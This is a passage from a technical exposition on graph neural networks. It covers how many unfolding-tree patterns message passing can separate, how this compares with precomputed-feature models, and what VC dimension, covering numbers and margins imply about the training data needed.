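$$S_k(v) = \big(x_v, \{\!\{S_{k-1}(u \setminus v) : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big), \qquad S_k(u \setminus v) = \big(x_u, \{\!\{S_{k-1}(w \setminus u) : w \in N(u),\ w \neq v\}\!\}\big),$$

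and at depth 0 both are just the node's colour. Two nodes have the same d-pattern if and only if they have the same trimmed tree of depth d.

The trimmed tree is itself a graph. Each vertex above the bottom level stands for a node of the original graph, and its parent and children match that node's neighbours one-to-one. By induction on t, a vertex at level d − t or closer to the root has the same t-pattern as its node. When t = d, this means the root has the same d-pattern as v, so the tree determines the pattern.

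*From patterns to trees.* We show by induction on k that $p_k(v)$ determines $S_k(v)$, and that $p_k(u)$ and $p_{k-1}(v)$ together determine the branch $S_k(u \setminus v)$. At k = 0 the colour is enough. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1. The pattern $p_k(v)$ contains the (k−1)-pattern of every neighbour u and the earlier patterns of v, so it determines every branch $S_{k-1}(u \setminus v)$ and therefore $S_k(v)$. The branch $S_k(u \setminus v)$ is $S_k(u)$ with one copy of $S_{k-1}(v \setminus u)$, the part that leads back to v, deleted. Together, $p_k(u)$ and $p_{k-1}(v)$ determine both the tree and the deleted part, so they determine the branch, because deleting equal members from equal multisets leaves equal multisets.

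For example, suppose v is red and its neighbour u is blue, with neighbours coloured {red, red, green}. One of the two reds is v. The pattern doesn't show which one, but removing either leaves {red, green}.

Krebs and Verbitsky use a different proof for graphs without features. In its main lemma, they reconstruct a tree to depth r + 1 from the root's tree to depth r − 1 and the neighbours' trees to depth r.

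### The formula

In a graph with degrees up to N, the root of a trimmed tree has at most N children. Every other vertex has one edge to its parent, so it has at most N − 1 children. Conversely, any coloured tree of depth at most d that obeys these limits is a graph with degrees up to N and is the trimmed tree of its own root. Counting d-patterns therefore means counting these trees.

Let B(k) be the number of possible branches of depth at most k. A branch of depth 0 is a colour, so B(0) = |C|. For a deeper branch, choose a colour for the top vertex and then fill N − 1 unordered places, each with one of the B(k−1) smaller branches or with nothing. That is a choice of N − 1 items from B(k−1) + 1 kinds, with repeats allowed, so

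$$B(k) = |C| \binom{B(k-1) + N - 1}{N - 1}, \qquad R(d) = |C| \binom{B(d-1) + N}{N},$$

where R(d) is the number of d-patterns. The root has N places instead of N − 1.

For N = 3 and one colour, B(0) = 1, B(1) = $\binom{3}{2}$ = 3, B(2) = $\binom{5}{2}$ = 10 and B(3) = $\binom{12}{2}$ = 66, so R(4) = $\binom{69}{3}$ = 52,394. These values of B match the entry *Number of unary-binary rooted trees of height at most n* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which continues with 2,278 and 2,598,060.

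| d | N = 3, one colour | N = 3, two colours | N = 4, one colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 910 | 70 |
| 3 | 286 | 2,076,440 | 82,251 |
| 4 | 52,394 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 1,975,391,620 | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁴² |

B(k) grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that its number of digits grows exponentially. For large values, B(k) is roughly a constant times B(k−1)^(N−1), so each layer multiplies the number of digits by about N − 1. The number of digits roughly doubles with each layer when N = 3 and triples when N = 4.

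Degrees up to 2 are an exception because the exponent is then 1. With one colour, R(d) is only $\binom{d+2}{2}$, since a node's pattern on a path or cycle depends only on its distances to the two ends, capped at d. With two colours, the count grows about fourfold per layer, which is exponential but not doubly exponential.

Real graphs contain only a tiny fraction of these patterns. A graph with n nodes has at most n of them, and the largest graph that Biondi and colleagues coloured has 989 million nodes, about half of R(5) for N = 3 and one colour. Many web pages have thousands of links, so far more patterns are possible than for N = 3. Regular structure further reduces the number of patterns a graph contains, to one if all nodes have the same degree and no features.

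### How much memory a node needs

A vector of b bits can take at most $2^b$ values, so giving every d-pattern its own vector takes at least $\log_2 R(d)$ bits per node. For N = 3 and one colour, this minimum is 15.7 bits at d = 4, 30.9 at d = 5 and 61.3 at d = 6. One 32-bit number per node could therefore be enough for five layers but not for six. With two colours, the minimum is 43.5 bits at d = 4.

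The bound roughly doubles with each layer when N = 3, and it rises much faster with larger degrees. A vector of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has 2,048 bits. On graphs without features, that is enough for 11 layers if degrees go up to 3. If degrees go up to 10, four layers need about 1,280 bits and five need about 11,500. This agrees with Alon and Yahav's observation that a network's vectors must grow exponentially with depth to keep all the information from distant nodes, a problem known as over-squashing.

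The argument applies to any architecture, activation function or training method, but only when one network has to separate all the patterns. Cui and colleagues found that 10-bit messages are sufficient for a graph of 1,000 nodes, which is possible because the names have to differ only within that graph. The bound also does not apply to the one-number networks of the previous section, because they assume unlimited precision.

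The number of bits is also only a minimum. The older method, whose rounding errors merged colours in tests by Biondi and colleagues, found only 11,582,482 of the 12,385,929 stable colours of a web graph with 41 million nodes, although 24 bits are enough to give each colour a distinct label.

### Message passing against precomputed features

Some architectures, such as Simple Graph Convolution and SIGN, avoid message passing during training. They first multiply node features by fixed matrices that describe the graph, such as powers of the adjacency matrix A, and then feed each node's results to an ordinary neural network. These models scale well because the multiplication runs only once, before training.

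Chen, Chen and Bruna (2020), in *On Graph Neural Networks versus Graph-Augmented MLPs*, ask how much this shortcut loses. Their general form computes

$$\tilde X_k = \omega_k(A)\,\varphi(X), \qquad Z = \rho\big([\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_K]\big),$$

where φ and ρ are learned functions that act on each node separately and the $\omega_k(A)$ are fixed matrices, usually reaching several hops. They count the classes of nodes that each kind of model can separate. For message passing with K layers, these classes are the K-patterns.

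#### The gap at small depths

Suppose the matrices are A and A², and the graphs have no features and degrees up to 3. Each node's features are its number of one-step walks, which is its degree, and its number of two-step walks, which is the sum of its neighbours' degrees. These two numbers have 16 possible combinations, while message passing with two layers has 20 patterns. For example, a node whose neighbours have degrees 1 and 3 gets the same features as one whose neighbours both have degree 2. The other three patterns are lost at nodes of degree 3.

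The k-th feature is at most 3ᵏ, so K features can take at most 4 · 10 · 28 · … · (3ᴷ + 1) combinations of values. At K = 10 this is less than $2^{88}$, whereas R(10) is about $2^{975}$.

#### The gap as a function of depth

For general features, let the matrices be the powers of $D^{-\alpha} A D^{-\beta}$, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. This covers the usual ways of scaling the adjacency matrix. Expanding the k-th power at node v gives a sum over all k-step walks $v, u_1, \dots, u_k$:

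$$\sum_{(u_1, \dots, u_k)} d_v^{-\alpha}\, d_{u_1}^{-(\alpha+\beta)} \cdots d_{u_{k-1}}^{-(\alpha+\beta)}\, d_{u_k}^{-\beta}\, \varphi(x_{u_k}).$$

A walk contributes only through the multiset of degrees of its middle nodes and the degree and colour of its last node, so the colours of the middle nodes and the order of their degrees have no effect. With degrees up to m there are at most $|C|\, m\, (k+m-2)^{m-1}$ types of walk. A node has at most $m^k$ walks, and the number of ways to distribute them among the types is of order $m^{k^m}$. The exponent is a polynomial in the depth k, and Chen, Chen and Bruna call this growth poly-exponential.

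For message passing with at least two colours and m at least 3, there are at least $(m-1)^{2^K - 1}$ patterns. The proof extends trees one level at a time, keeping only those in which each of the $2^K$ possible sequences of K colours occurs on some path from the root. For each sequence, all the vertices at its end get the same number of red children, between 1 and m − 1, and the rest of their children are blue. Every vertex then has a child of each colour, so one of them can stand for its parent whichever colour the parent has. Different choices give different trees, so each tree has $(m-1)^{2^K}$ extensions. The bound is far from tight. For m = 3 and K = 3 it gives 128, while the exact number of two-colour patterns with all degrees equal to 3 is 26,488. It still shows that the exponent is exponential in the depth.

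Scaling the matrix differently would not make the precomputed features as expressive as message passing. Chen, Chen and Bruna prove a related result for every family of matrices that depends only on the structure of the graph. For example, two trees can each have a root with one red and one blue child, each with two children of its own. In the first tree, the red child has two red children and the blue child has two blue ones. In the second, each child has one red and one blue child. Without its colours the tree is symmetric, so any matrix that ignores node order gives the four bottom vertices equal weight at the root. Both trees have two red and two blue vertices at the bottom, so the precomputed features agree. Two rounds of message passing separate the roots, because the first tree has two walks from the root through a red child to a red grandchild and the second has one.

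The same argument applies to deeper trees, where the features depend only on the number of vertices of each colour at each level. For a wide range of these numbers, at least $2^{2^{K-1} - 1}$ different trees share them. At K = 5, message passing therefore separates at least 32,768 trees that have the same precomputed features. Conversely, K + 1 layers of message passing separate everything that the powers up to K of the scaled matrix can. The extra layer accounts for the degree of the last node on each walk, which the scaling uses, as in a GCN.

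The result holds for linear operators, but an appendix wrongly extends it to all operators that respect node order, including non-linear ones. The appendix's proof assumes that swapping any two vertices on the same level leaves the tree unchanged, which is false when they have different parents. A whole message-passing network is a counterexample, because it is such an operator and precomputing its output would lose nothing.

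#### Separating whole graphs

At graph level, the difference between colour refinement and walk counts mostly disappears. But Chen, Chen and Bruna give a pair of 14-node graphs that two rounds of colour refinement separate and the powers of the adjacency matrix A do not. In the first graph, both nodes of degree 4 have neighbours with degrees 3, 2, 2 and 1. In the second, one node of degree 4 has neighbours with degrees 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the other has neighbours with degrees 3, 3, 1 and 1. All four lists add up to 8, and the two graphs have the same walk counts at every length.

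Such pairs are rare. On five real datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 graphs, with node features removed, both methods separated all the different graphs at depth 2. Chen, Chen and Bruna also prove that two matrices, D and $A D^{-\alpha}$, are enough to distinguish almost all pairs of graphs with up to n nodes. However, the proof needs α to be so large that the sum of $d_u^{-\alpha}$ over the neighbours determines all their degrees. For n = 1,000, α has to be more than about 6,900, and the term for a neighbour of degree 2 would then round to 0 in 64-bit floating point.

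#### Separating nodes in real graphs

Chen, Chen and Bruna also counted the classes of nodes in three citation networks, again without features. In each cell below, the first number is for message passing and the second is for the powers of A up to the same depth.

| Depth | Cora (2,708 nodes) | Citeseer (3,327 nodes) | Pubmed (19,717 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 / 37 | 31 / 31 | 82 / 82 |
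| 2 | 1,589 / 756 | 984 / 506 | 8,059 / 3,762 |
| 3 | 2,301 / 2,158 | 1,855 / 1,550 | 12,814 / 12,014 |
| 4 | 2,363 / 2,359 | 2,074 / 2,019 | 12,990 / 12,979 |
| 5 | 2,365 / 2,365 | 2,122 / 2,115 | 12,998 / 12,998 |

At depth 2, message passing separates about twice as many classes on all three networks. The difference shrinks at greater depths, although in theory it should grow. Both counts are approaching the limit set by the number of nodes and the graph's symmetries, so the doubly exponential growth never appears.

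#### Counting walks and finding communities

Precomputed features do not preserve the sequence of colours along a walk, so it should be hard to use them to count walks with a given sequence. A k-layer message-passing network can count such walks of length k. Chen, Chen and Bruna group rooted graphs that have the same precomputed features, and find exponentially many groups within which the count takes exponentially many values.

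They tested this by colouring nodes alternately blue and red by node number. On the Cora graph, the models had to predict the number of blue → blue → blue walks from each node. On a random graph with 1,000 nodes, all of degree 6, the walks had one more blue step. The table gives the squared error on test nodes divided by the variance of the correct answers, so a model that always predicts the average scores about 1.

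| Model | Cora graph | Random graph |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| Powers of A up to the walk length | 0.156 | 0.021 |
| Twice as many powers of A | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| Powers of the GCN's scaled matrix | 0.579 | 0.158 |
| Twice as many powers of the scaled matrix | 0.579 | 0.152 |

GIN was clearly best on both graphs, as the theory predicts. But on the random graph, the powers of A explained about 98% of the variation. The theorem concerns exact counts over all possible neighbourhoods, and a model can be wrong on exponentially many of them and still be approximately right on typical ones.

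Another experiment, on community detection, tested learning more than separation. The task was to recover two hidden groups in random graphs where the chance of an edge depends on whether its ends belong to the same group. A model using powers of A up to 120 did worse than the same model using powers of the Bethe Hessian, a matrix known to suit this problem. The researchers supplied the best value for that matrix's data-dependent parameter. A 60-layer message-passing network that used A and A² in each layer did about as well as the Bethe Hessian model, although no one had supplied it with that matrix. So precomputed features can be enough if someone already knows which ones to use.

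### What one more layer adds

Going by the formula, each layer seems to matter more than the one before. For N = 3 and one colour, adding a second layer multiplies the number of possible patterns by 5. The next three layers multiply it by 14, 183 and about 37,700 in turn.

On the citation networks, by contrast, the later layers add few new patterns. On Cora, the second layer adds 1,552 patterns, the third 712, the fourth 62 and the fifth 2. By then, most nodes have a unique pattern. Some of the others never will, because two papers whose only link is to the same third paper have equal patterns at every depth unless their features differ. Real features would separate most nodes even sooner. On a graph like Cora, separation alone is therefore a weak reason to use more than three layers.

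The pattern count for one graph shows whether a network of a given depth could fit that graph, but the rule that determines the answers may need more layers. Suppose the correct answer at a node depends on a colour five hops away. If every node in the training graph has its own 3-pattern, some three-layer network gives the right answer at every node, but only by storing an answer for each pattern. In a new graph, the same 3-pattern can occur with a different colour five hops away, and the stored answer may then be wrong.

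### What a count can and cannot prove

If architecture X separates a set of nodes into more classes than architecture Y, then X separates some pair of nodes that Y merges. Otherwise every class of Y would lie inside a class of X, and Y would have at least as many classes as X. The larger count does not prove that X separates every pair that Y separates.

In the triangle with a tail, two models can produce the same number of classes but separate different nodes. Two layers of message passing sort the six nodes into four classes: {a, b, d}, {c}, {e} and {f}. A model that ignores the edges apart from one precomputed feature, the number of other nodes within two steps, also has four classes, because the feature is 3 for a, b and e, 4 for c, 5 for d and 2 for f. Message passing separates a from e but not from d, while the precomputed feature separates a from d but not from e. If a task depends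 on one of these differences, the class counts do not help in choosing between the models.

Counting the other nodes within two steps of each node lets models with precomputed features distinguish some graphs that message-passing networks cannot. The count is 4 for every node of a 6-cycle and 2 for every node of two separate triangles, and no message-passing network can tell these two graphs apart. Chen, Chen and Bruna make this point using A² with all positive entries replaced by 1, but that matrix does not separate the graphs, because each of its rows has exactly three ones in both. Adding each node to its own neighbours before squaring fixes the example, giving five ones per row for the 6-cycle and three for the triangles.

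One set of classes refines another if any two nodes that share a class in the first also share a class in the second, which is how Grohe defines refinement for colourings. If the two sets also have the same number of classes, they are identical. The classes after d + 1 layers always refine those after d layers, so if an extra layer leaves the count unchanged, it leaves the classes unchanged too. When nodes have no features, the classes from K layers of message passing also refine those from the powers of A up to K, because the K-pattern determines the number of walks of each length up to K. On Cora at depth 5, both methods have 2,365 classes, so they separate exactly the same pairs of nodes.

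Even a real difference may be useless for the task. Giving each node a random number as a feature produces n classes on any graph with n nodes, the largest possible count, but the new distinctions are noise. Extra classes also give a network more outputs to learn from the same data. A count ignores class sizes, so splitting one node off a class of a thousand raises it by one, the same as dividing the class in half. If labels are available, the accuracy ceiling described earlier is more useful than a count, because it rises only when a split puts nodes or graphs with different correct answers into different classes.

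## Judging how much training data is needed

A class of networks that can separate many patterns can also memorise many unrelated answers, and a network that memorises its training data may do badly on new inputs. The number of patterns a class can separate therefore affects how much training data it needs. This capacity to fit unrelated answers is measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. For example, three inputs have eight possible yes-or-no labellings. If the class contains a model for each of the eight, it shatters the three inputs, and its VC dimension is at least 3.

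### Capacity as a pattern count

For node labels, suppose that features come from a finite set and no node has more than N neighbours, so there are R(d) possible d-patterns. Given one node for each pattern, for any choice of yes-or-no labels there is a sufficiently wide network with d rounds of message passing that outputs them, so the class shatters all R(d) nodes. Any larger set contains two nodes with the same d-pattern, and every such network gives them the same label. With unlimited width, the VC dimension is therefore exactly R(d).

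Morris, Geerts and colleagues (2023) proved the corresponding result for whole graphs in *WL meet VC*. Consider graphs with at most n nodes and features from a finite set, and let m be the largest number of them that d rounds of colour refinement can distinguish from one another. Any m + 1 of these graphs include two with the same colour histogram, so no d-layer network can label those two differently, whatever its aggregation and readout. Conversely, a wide enough network can compute an indicator for each of the m histograms, and its final-layer weights can be chosen to output "yes" for any subset of them. The VC dimension is therefore m.

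There are 18 different graphs with at most four nodes and no features. Their lists of degrees all differ, so one round of message passing separates them, and one-layer networks have VC dimension 18 on these graphs. A network with no message-passing layers can use only the number of nodes, so its VC dimension is 4. The number of graphs that a network can tell apart grows without limit as the maximum number of nodes grows, so the VC dimension on graphs of every size is infinite.

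The same proofs work for more expressive architectures once a stronger colouring, such as k-WL, replaces colour refinement. By this measure, a greater ability to distinguish graphs can increase the need for data but never reduce it.

### From capacity to a number of examples

Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, restate the classical theorem that links the VC dimension D to the number M of training examples:

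$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(eM/D)}{M}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is the share of wrong answers on the training examples and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the expected share on new inputs from the same source. The examples must be independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every network in the class at once, including the one that training selects.

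The bound is uninformative until the number of training examples far exceeds the VC dimension. With fewer than about five examples per pattern, the first square root alone exceeds 1. Even a network with no training errors needs about 37 examples per pattern before the bound drops below 50%, the error rate of coin flipping.

The table applies the theorem to graphs without features and with degrees up to 3. The third column gives the number of examples that guarantees a gap of at most 10 percentage points with δ = 5%. The last column gives the number needed in a much easier case where all patterns are equally common and each has one fixed answer. In that case, the network memorises the answers it has seen and guesses the rest, so its error falls to 10% once it has seen 80% of the patterns.

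| Layers | Patterns | Examples for the guarantee | Examples in the easy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9,200 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 39,000 | 32 |
| 3 | 286 | 500,000 | 460 |
| 4 | 52,394 | 89 million | 84,000 |

The guarantee requires so many training examples because it covers noisy labels, every possible distribution of patterns and even a badly chosen network. Both columns nevertheless grow roughly in proportion to the number of patterns. If the answers for different patterns are unrelated, no learning method can manage with fewer examples than the last column lists, because the training data contain no information about the answer for a pattern that never occurred in them. The number of patterns is therefore the right measure for such tasks, but in most real tasks the answers are related.

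Rademacher complexity, which Vasileiou and colleagues also survey, measures how well the class can fit coin-flip labels on the actual training inputs. With 2,000 examples spread evenly over 20 patterns, the best possible network matches only about 54% of the coin flips, so high training accuracy on the real labels is evidence that the network will do well on new data. If every training graph has its own histogram, as in most of the benchmarks that Zopf checked, a wide network can match all the coin flips, and the bound again gives no useful guarantee.

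Node labels raise a further difficulty because nodes in the same graph are not independent examples. Neighbouring nodes share large parts of their unfolding trees. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, some researchers assume that each example is a separate draw of a graph, a node and a label, while others draw nodes from one fixed graph. Neither assumption is widely accepted. Several papers make neither assumption and study only how well a network fills in the missing labels of a graph it has already seen.

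### Networks of fixed width

Real networks have limited width, and for these Morris and colleagues proved a bound that depends only weakly on the patterns. It covers networks with sum aggregation, d layers of width w and a single linear map and activation in each layer. Such a network has P = w(2wd + d + 1) + 1 parameters, or 24,833 for three layers of width 64. If the activation is ReLU and no graph has more than u colours, the VC dimension is at most of order

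$$d \, P \log(uP).$$

Raising u from 10 to 1,000 increases this bound for the example network by only about a third.

The proof merges all nodes of the same colour in a graph. A star with 1,000 leaves becomes a graph of two nodes, where the centre receives the leaf's vector multiplied by 1,000 and the leaf receives the centre's vector once. The network computes the same values on at most u nodes. Written out layer by layer, this computation is an ordinary neural network with shared weights, so known bounds apply to it.

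The quantity u is the number of colours in one graph, not in the whole collection. If all nodes of a graph have the same degree and no features, u is 1. The bound is therefore finite on the family of all such graphs, although colour refinement separates infinitely many of them by degree.

The known bounds are much weaker for smooth activations. In *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024) give an upper bound for the logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent that grows with the square of the number of colours. They suspect that the difference reflects the limits of current proof techniques, but they have no lower bound for comparison. They also note that although many colours within each graph raise the VC dimension, many different colours across the training set give the network more distinct examples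 to learn from.

To test the first effect, D'Inverno and colleagues sorted the NCI1 molecules by their number of nodes per colour and split them into four groups. They report that the gap between training and test accuracy varied as the theory predicts. But the first three groups have similar numbers of colours, between 24,489 and 26,569, and only the fourth differs much, with 16,348. Its molecules are also more symmetric, which may affect the gap in other ways.

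Width can matter even when colour refinement separates every graph. Morris and colleagues assigned random labels to trees in which the root has two children, one with m leaves and the other with n. There are 34 such trees with 70 nodes. Networks of width 4 never got above 75% accuracy on them, while networks of width 64 or 256 fitted almost all the labels.

### One parameter and graphs of any size

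If the graphs may have any number of colours, the VC dimension can be infinite even when the width is fixed. Morris and colleagues showed this for networks with two layers of width two. The one-parameter network of Daniëls and Geerts, mentioned earlier, is an example with only one layer of width one.

In that network every node starts with the value 1, and the layer computes sin(½π · γ · (1 + degree)), where γ is the parameter. The readout adds up the results. To shatter b graphs, they build graph number j with one special node of degree $4^j - 1$, while every other node has degree $4^{b+1} - 1$. The parameter stores the labels as digits in base 4. At the ordinary nodes the sine is 0, and at the special node it reads off digit number j. For two graphs:

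| Labels wanted | γ | Output on graph 1 | Output on graph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| no, yes | 1/16 | 0.38 | 1 |
| yes, yes | 5/16 | 0.92 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2/3, the single parameter produces all four labellings. A piecewise linear activation can do the same with two parameters.

The infinite VC dimension is less of a problem in practice. Each of the two graphs already has 66 nodes, and shattering ten graphs in this way requires graphs with 4,194,306 nodes. The parameter also needs more digits for every additional graph. A network with P parameters of 32 bits each can be in at most $2^{32P}$ different states, and shattering K graphs requires $2^K$ different networks, so K cannot exceed 32P. For the example network with 24,833 parameters, that limit is about 795,000, which is far too large to explain why such networks learn from a few thousand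 graphs.

### The histogram experiment

Morris and colleagues also tested whether the number of distinguishable graphs predicts how well trained networks generalise. They counted the distinct histograms in six collections of molecules and proteins after each round of colour refinement. They trained networks of width 64 with zero to six layers on a random 90% of the graphs in each collection, tested them on the other 10%, and repeated this five times. The table shows three of the collections, with training and test accuracy in per cent.

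| Layers | Mutagenicity: histograms | Train / test | Enzymes: histograms | Train / test | MCF-7: histograms | Train / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,819 | 77.2 / 75.7 | 385 | 40.7 / 33.7 | 11,533 | 91.7 / 91.9 |
| 1 | 3,624 | 90.9 / 82.0 | 595 | 66.7 / 52.3 | 25,417 | 91.8 / 91.9 |
| 2 | 4,239 | 96.9 / 82.5 | 595 | 93.5 / 62.7 | 26,872 | 92.0 / 92.1 |
| 3 | 4,317 | 99.4 / 82.8 | 595 | 98.0 / 58.7 | 27,048 | 92.1 / 92.1 |
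| 4 | 4,317 | 99.1 / 82.7 | 595 | 99.8 / 62.7 | 27,059 | 92.0 / 92.1 |

The theory seems to hold on Mutagenicity. The number of histograms rises from 2,819 to 4,317 over three layers and then levels off, and the gap between training and test accuracy rises from 1.5 to 16.6 points and then levels off too. The results on NCI1 and NCI109 look similar. Morris and colleagues conclude that the results largely confirm their theorems.

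Test accuracy on Mutagenicity rose from 75.7% to 82.8% over the same three layers, but training accuracy rose faster, which widened the gap. Choosing the depth with the smallest gap would therefore have selected the network with the lowest test accuracy.

On Enzymes, the number of distinguishable graphs does not explain the gap between training and test accuracy. The number stays at 595 from one layer to two, while the gap more than doubles. (Morris and colleagues report an increase from 14.4 to 39.9 points, but their average accuracies for two layers, 93.5% and 62.7%, differ by only 30.8 points.) A one-layer network could in principle have fitted nearly every graph, but training accuracy reached only 66.7%. The second layer made fitting easier without making more graphs distinguishable. The accuracies are also noisy because each test set had only 60 graphs.

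On MCF-7, by contrast, the number of histograms more than doubles from zero layers to one, but the gap between training and test accuracy remains near zero. Training accuracy stays close to 92% at every depth, so these networks had memorised almost nothing that could fail on new molecules. In a companion experiment on the same molecules, five-layer networks of width 256 reached 99.7% training accuracy and 94.0% test accuracy. Even networks of width 16 reached 96.0% in training, so it is unclear why the networks above, which had width 64, stayed near 92%.

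At four layers, all three collections have about 1.1 distinct histograms per training graph. The VC theorem therefore gives almost the same limit for all three, but the gaps are 16, 37 and 0 points. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit, and at these sizes that limit is above 100%.

The amount of training data needed depends on the labels as well as the graphs, but counting histograms leaves the labels out. *Graph Representational Learning* describes an experiment that replaced a growing share of the labels in Mutagenicity, NCI109 and a third molecule collection with random ones. The networks still fitted the training labels, but test error rose sharply, even though the graphs, and hence the patterns and the VC dimension, stayed the same.

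### Measuring how far apart two patterns are

Counting patterns also ignores how similar they are. A node with 100 red neighbours has a different 1-pattern from a node with 101, just as it does from a node with none. The VC argument requires separate examples for each pattern, as if the answer for 100 neighbours were no help in predicting the answer for 101.

The Tree Mover's Distance, which Chuang and Jegelka introduced in 2022, measures how much two unfolding trees differ. It is the difference between the two root features plus the smallest total distance between paired subtrees, over all ways of pairing the subtrees below one root with those below the other. The distance between two subtrees is calculated in the same way. If one root has fewer children, single vertices with feature 0 replace the missing subtrees. This description weights all levels equally, but the general definition allows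 different weights.

In the triangle with a tail, with the feature 1 at every node, nodes a and d have the same 2-pattern but different 3-patterns. To compute the distance between their depth-3 trees, we pair the subtrees of b and c below a with those of e and c below d. The two subtrees of c are identical, so pairing them adds nothing to the distance. In the other pair, b has children a and c, which have two and three children, and e has children d and f, which have two children and one. Pairing a with d adds nothing, and pairing c with f leaves two of c's children without partners, each of which adds 1. The distance is therefore 2.

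No other pairing gives a smaller distance, because the trees have 19 and 17 vertices and each unpaired vertex adds 1. The depth-3 tree of f has only 7 vertices, and its distance from the tree of a is 12. Colour refinement gives a, d and f three different colours after round 3, but a is much closer to d than to f.

The distance between two whole graphs is computed by pairing the unfolding trees of all nodes in one graph with those in the other, again adding blanks if the graphs differ in size. This distance is 0 between the 6-cycle and the two triangles at every depth.

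### Covering the space of patterns

A message-passing network built from functions that change slowly also changes slowly with this distance. Suppose that in each of d layers the message function stretches distances by a factor of at most $L_g$ and the update function by at most $L_f$, and that the final classifier stretches them by at most $L_c$. With sum aggregation and a sum readout, *Graph Representational Learning* proves that

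$$\|h(G) - h(H)\| \le L_c\, 2^d \,(L_f L_g)^d \cdot \mathrm{TMD}(G, H),$$

where h(G) is the network's output on G and the trees have d + 1 levels. (The theorem also allows different factors in each layer.) The reason is that a layer can change a node's vector only as much as its own old vector and its neighbours' old vectors differ, and the distance adds up the same differences over paired neighbours. The factor 2 in each layer arises because both sources contribute.

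Suppose now that the correct answer also changes slowly, by at most C per unit of distance, and that the network's output changes by at most L. If a training graph H lies within distance r of a new graph G, then

$$|h(G) - y(G)| \le |h(H) - y(H)| + (L + C)\,r,$$

where y is the correct answer. The training set therefore does not have to contain every pattern. It has to contain one example within distance r of everything that may come up. The smallest number of examples that achieves this is the covering number of the space.

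Nodes without features and with up to 1,000 neighbours have 1,001 possible depth-1 patterns, and the distance between two patterns is their difference in degree. With r = 10, one example covers up to 21 degrees, so 48 suitably spaced examples cover all 1,001 patterns. If the network's output and the correct answer each change by at most 0.01 per neighbour, the error on a new node exceeds the training error by at most 0.2. Vasileiou and colleagues list five papers from 2022 to 2024 that use covering numbers to derive formal bounds for message-passing networks.

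The argument is useful only if L is small enough. With three layers and all factors equal to 1, L is at most 8, but if every message and update function has a factor of 2, the limit rises to 512. Weights as large as powers of N + 1, as in the networks that give each pattern its own output, make it enormous. The argument also requires the answer to vary smoothly. Whether a node has an even number of neighbours changes with every added neighbour, so nearby examples don't help, and only counting patterns gives a reasonable estimate of the data required.

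*Graph Representational Learning* bounds the difference between test and training error in classification, assuming that the probability of each class changes slowly with a chosen distance between graphs. The bound has two parts. One grows with the width of the network, the size of its weights and the largest degree, but a larger training set can offset this growth. The other grows with the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph, so a few unusual test graphs can make it large. It is also large when the test graphs are much larger than the training graphs.

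A limit on how fast outputs change still allows a network to squeeze different graphs together. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, therefore asks for control in both directions:

$$c\,\rho(G,H) \le \|F(G) - F(H)\| \le C\,\rho(G,H),$$

where F(G) is the network's vector for G, ρ is a distance between graphs, and c and C are positive constants. Sums of a smooth function of the neighbours' vectors cannot achieve this, as Amir and colleagues proved. Sverdlov replaces the sum with an aggregation based on the distance between whole multisets. The resulting network keeps both guarantees and separates everything that colour refinement separates. In two tests that require passing information across a graph, it kept 100% accuracy up to a distance of 15 steps. These tests show that distant information survives, not how many examples the network needs.

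### When more distinguishing power helps

Stronger architectures change the distances between graphs. If every node receives the number of triangles through it as an extra feature, the 6-cycle and the two triangles are no longer at distance 0. The roots alone now contribute 1 for each of the six pairs. If the correct answer depends on triangles, the network needs this separation. If it does not, the new feature moves graphs with the same answer apart, and the same training set covers less of the space.

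*Graph Representational Learning* obtained its earlier result, that moderate expressive power gave the lowest test error, on graphs whose labels depended on the number of cycles. The best model there was a message-passing network with cycle counts as extra node features. The paper also proves, in one specific setting, that the best network is exactly as expressive as it needs to be to capture how the labels depend on the graphs. The researchers chose that dependence in the experiment, but nobody knows it in advance on real data, so the result is more useful for explaining overfitting than for choosing an architecture.

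Margins lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose a network or a histogram turns each graph into a vector, and a flat boundary separates the two classes. The data has margin λ if all vectors lie in a ball of radius r and every weighted average of "yes" vectors is at least 2λ away from every weighted average of "no" vectors. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* proves that the VC dimension for such data is of order $r^2/\lambda^2$, both for histograms and for message-passing networks with a flat boundary on top. For histograms scaled to length 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a VC dimension of order 100, whether there are 50 colours or 50,000.

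Extra distinguishing power helps when it increases the margin. For example, the 6-cycle and the two triangles have equal scaled vectors until the starting colours record whether each node lies in a triangle. The two graphs then share no colour, and their vectors are √2 apart, the maximum distance between histograms of length 1.

But extra power can also shrink the margin. Suppose each class has k graphs. If all graphs in a class have the same scaled histogram and the two classes share no colours, λ is 1/√2 and the capacity is of order 2. If the colours are then refined until no two graphs share any, the closest mixtures of the two classes are their averages, at distance √(2/k), so λ falls to 1/√(2k) and the capacity rises to order 2k, the number of graphs. The refined colouring separates all 2k graphs but gives no reason to expect correct answers on a new one.

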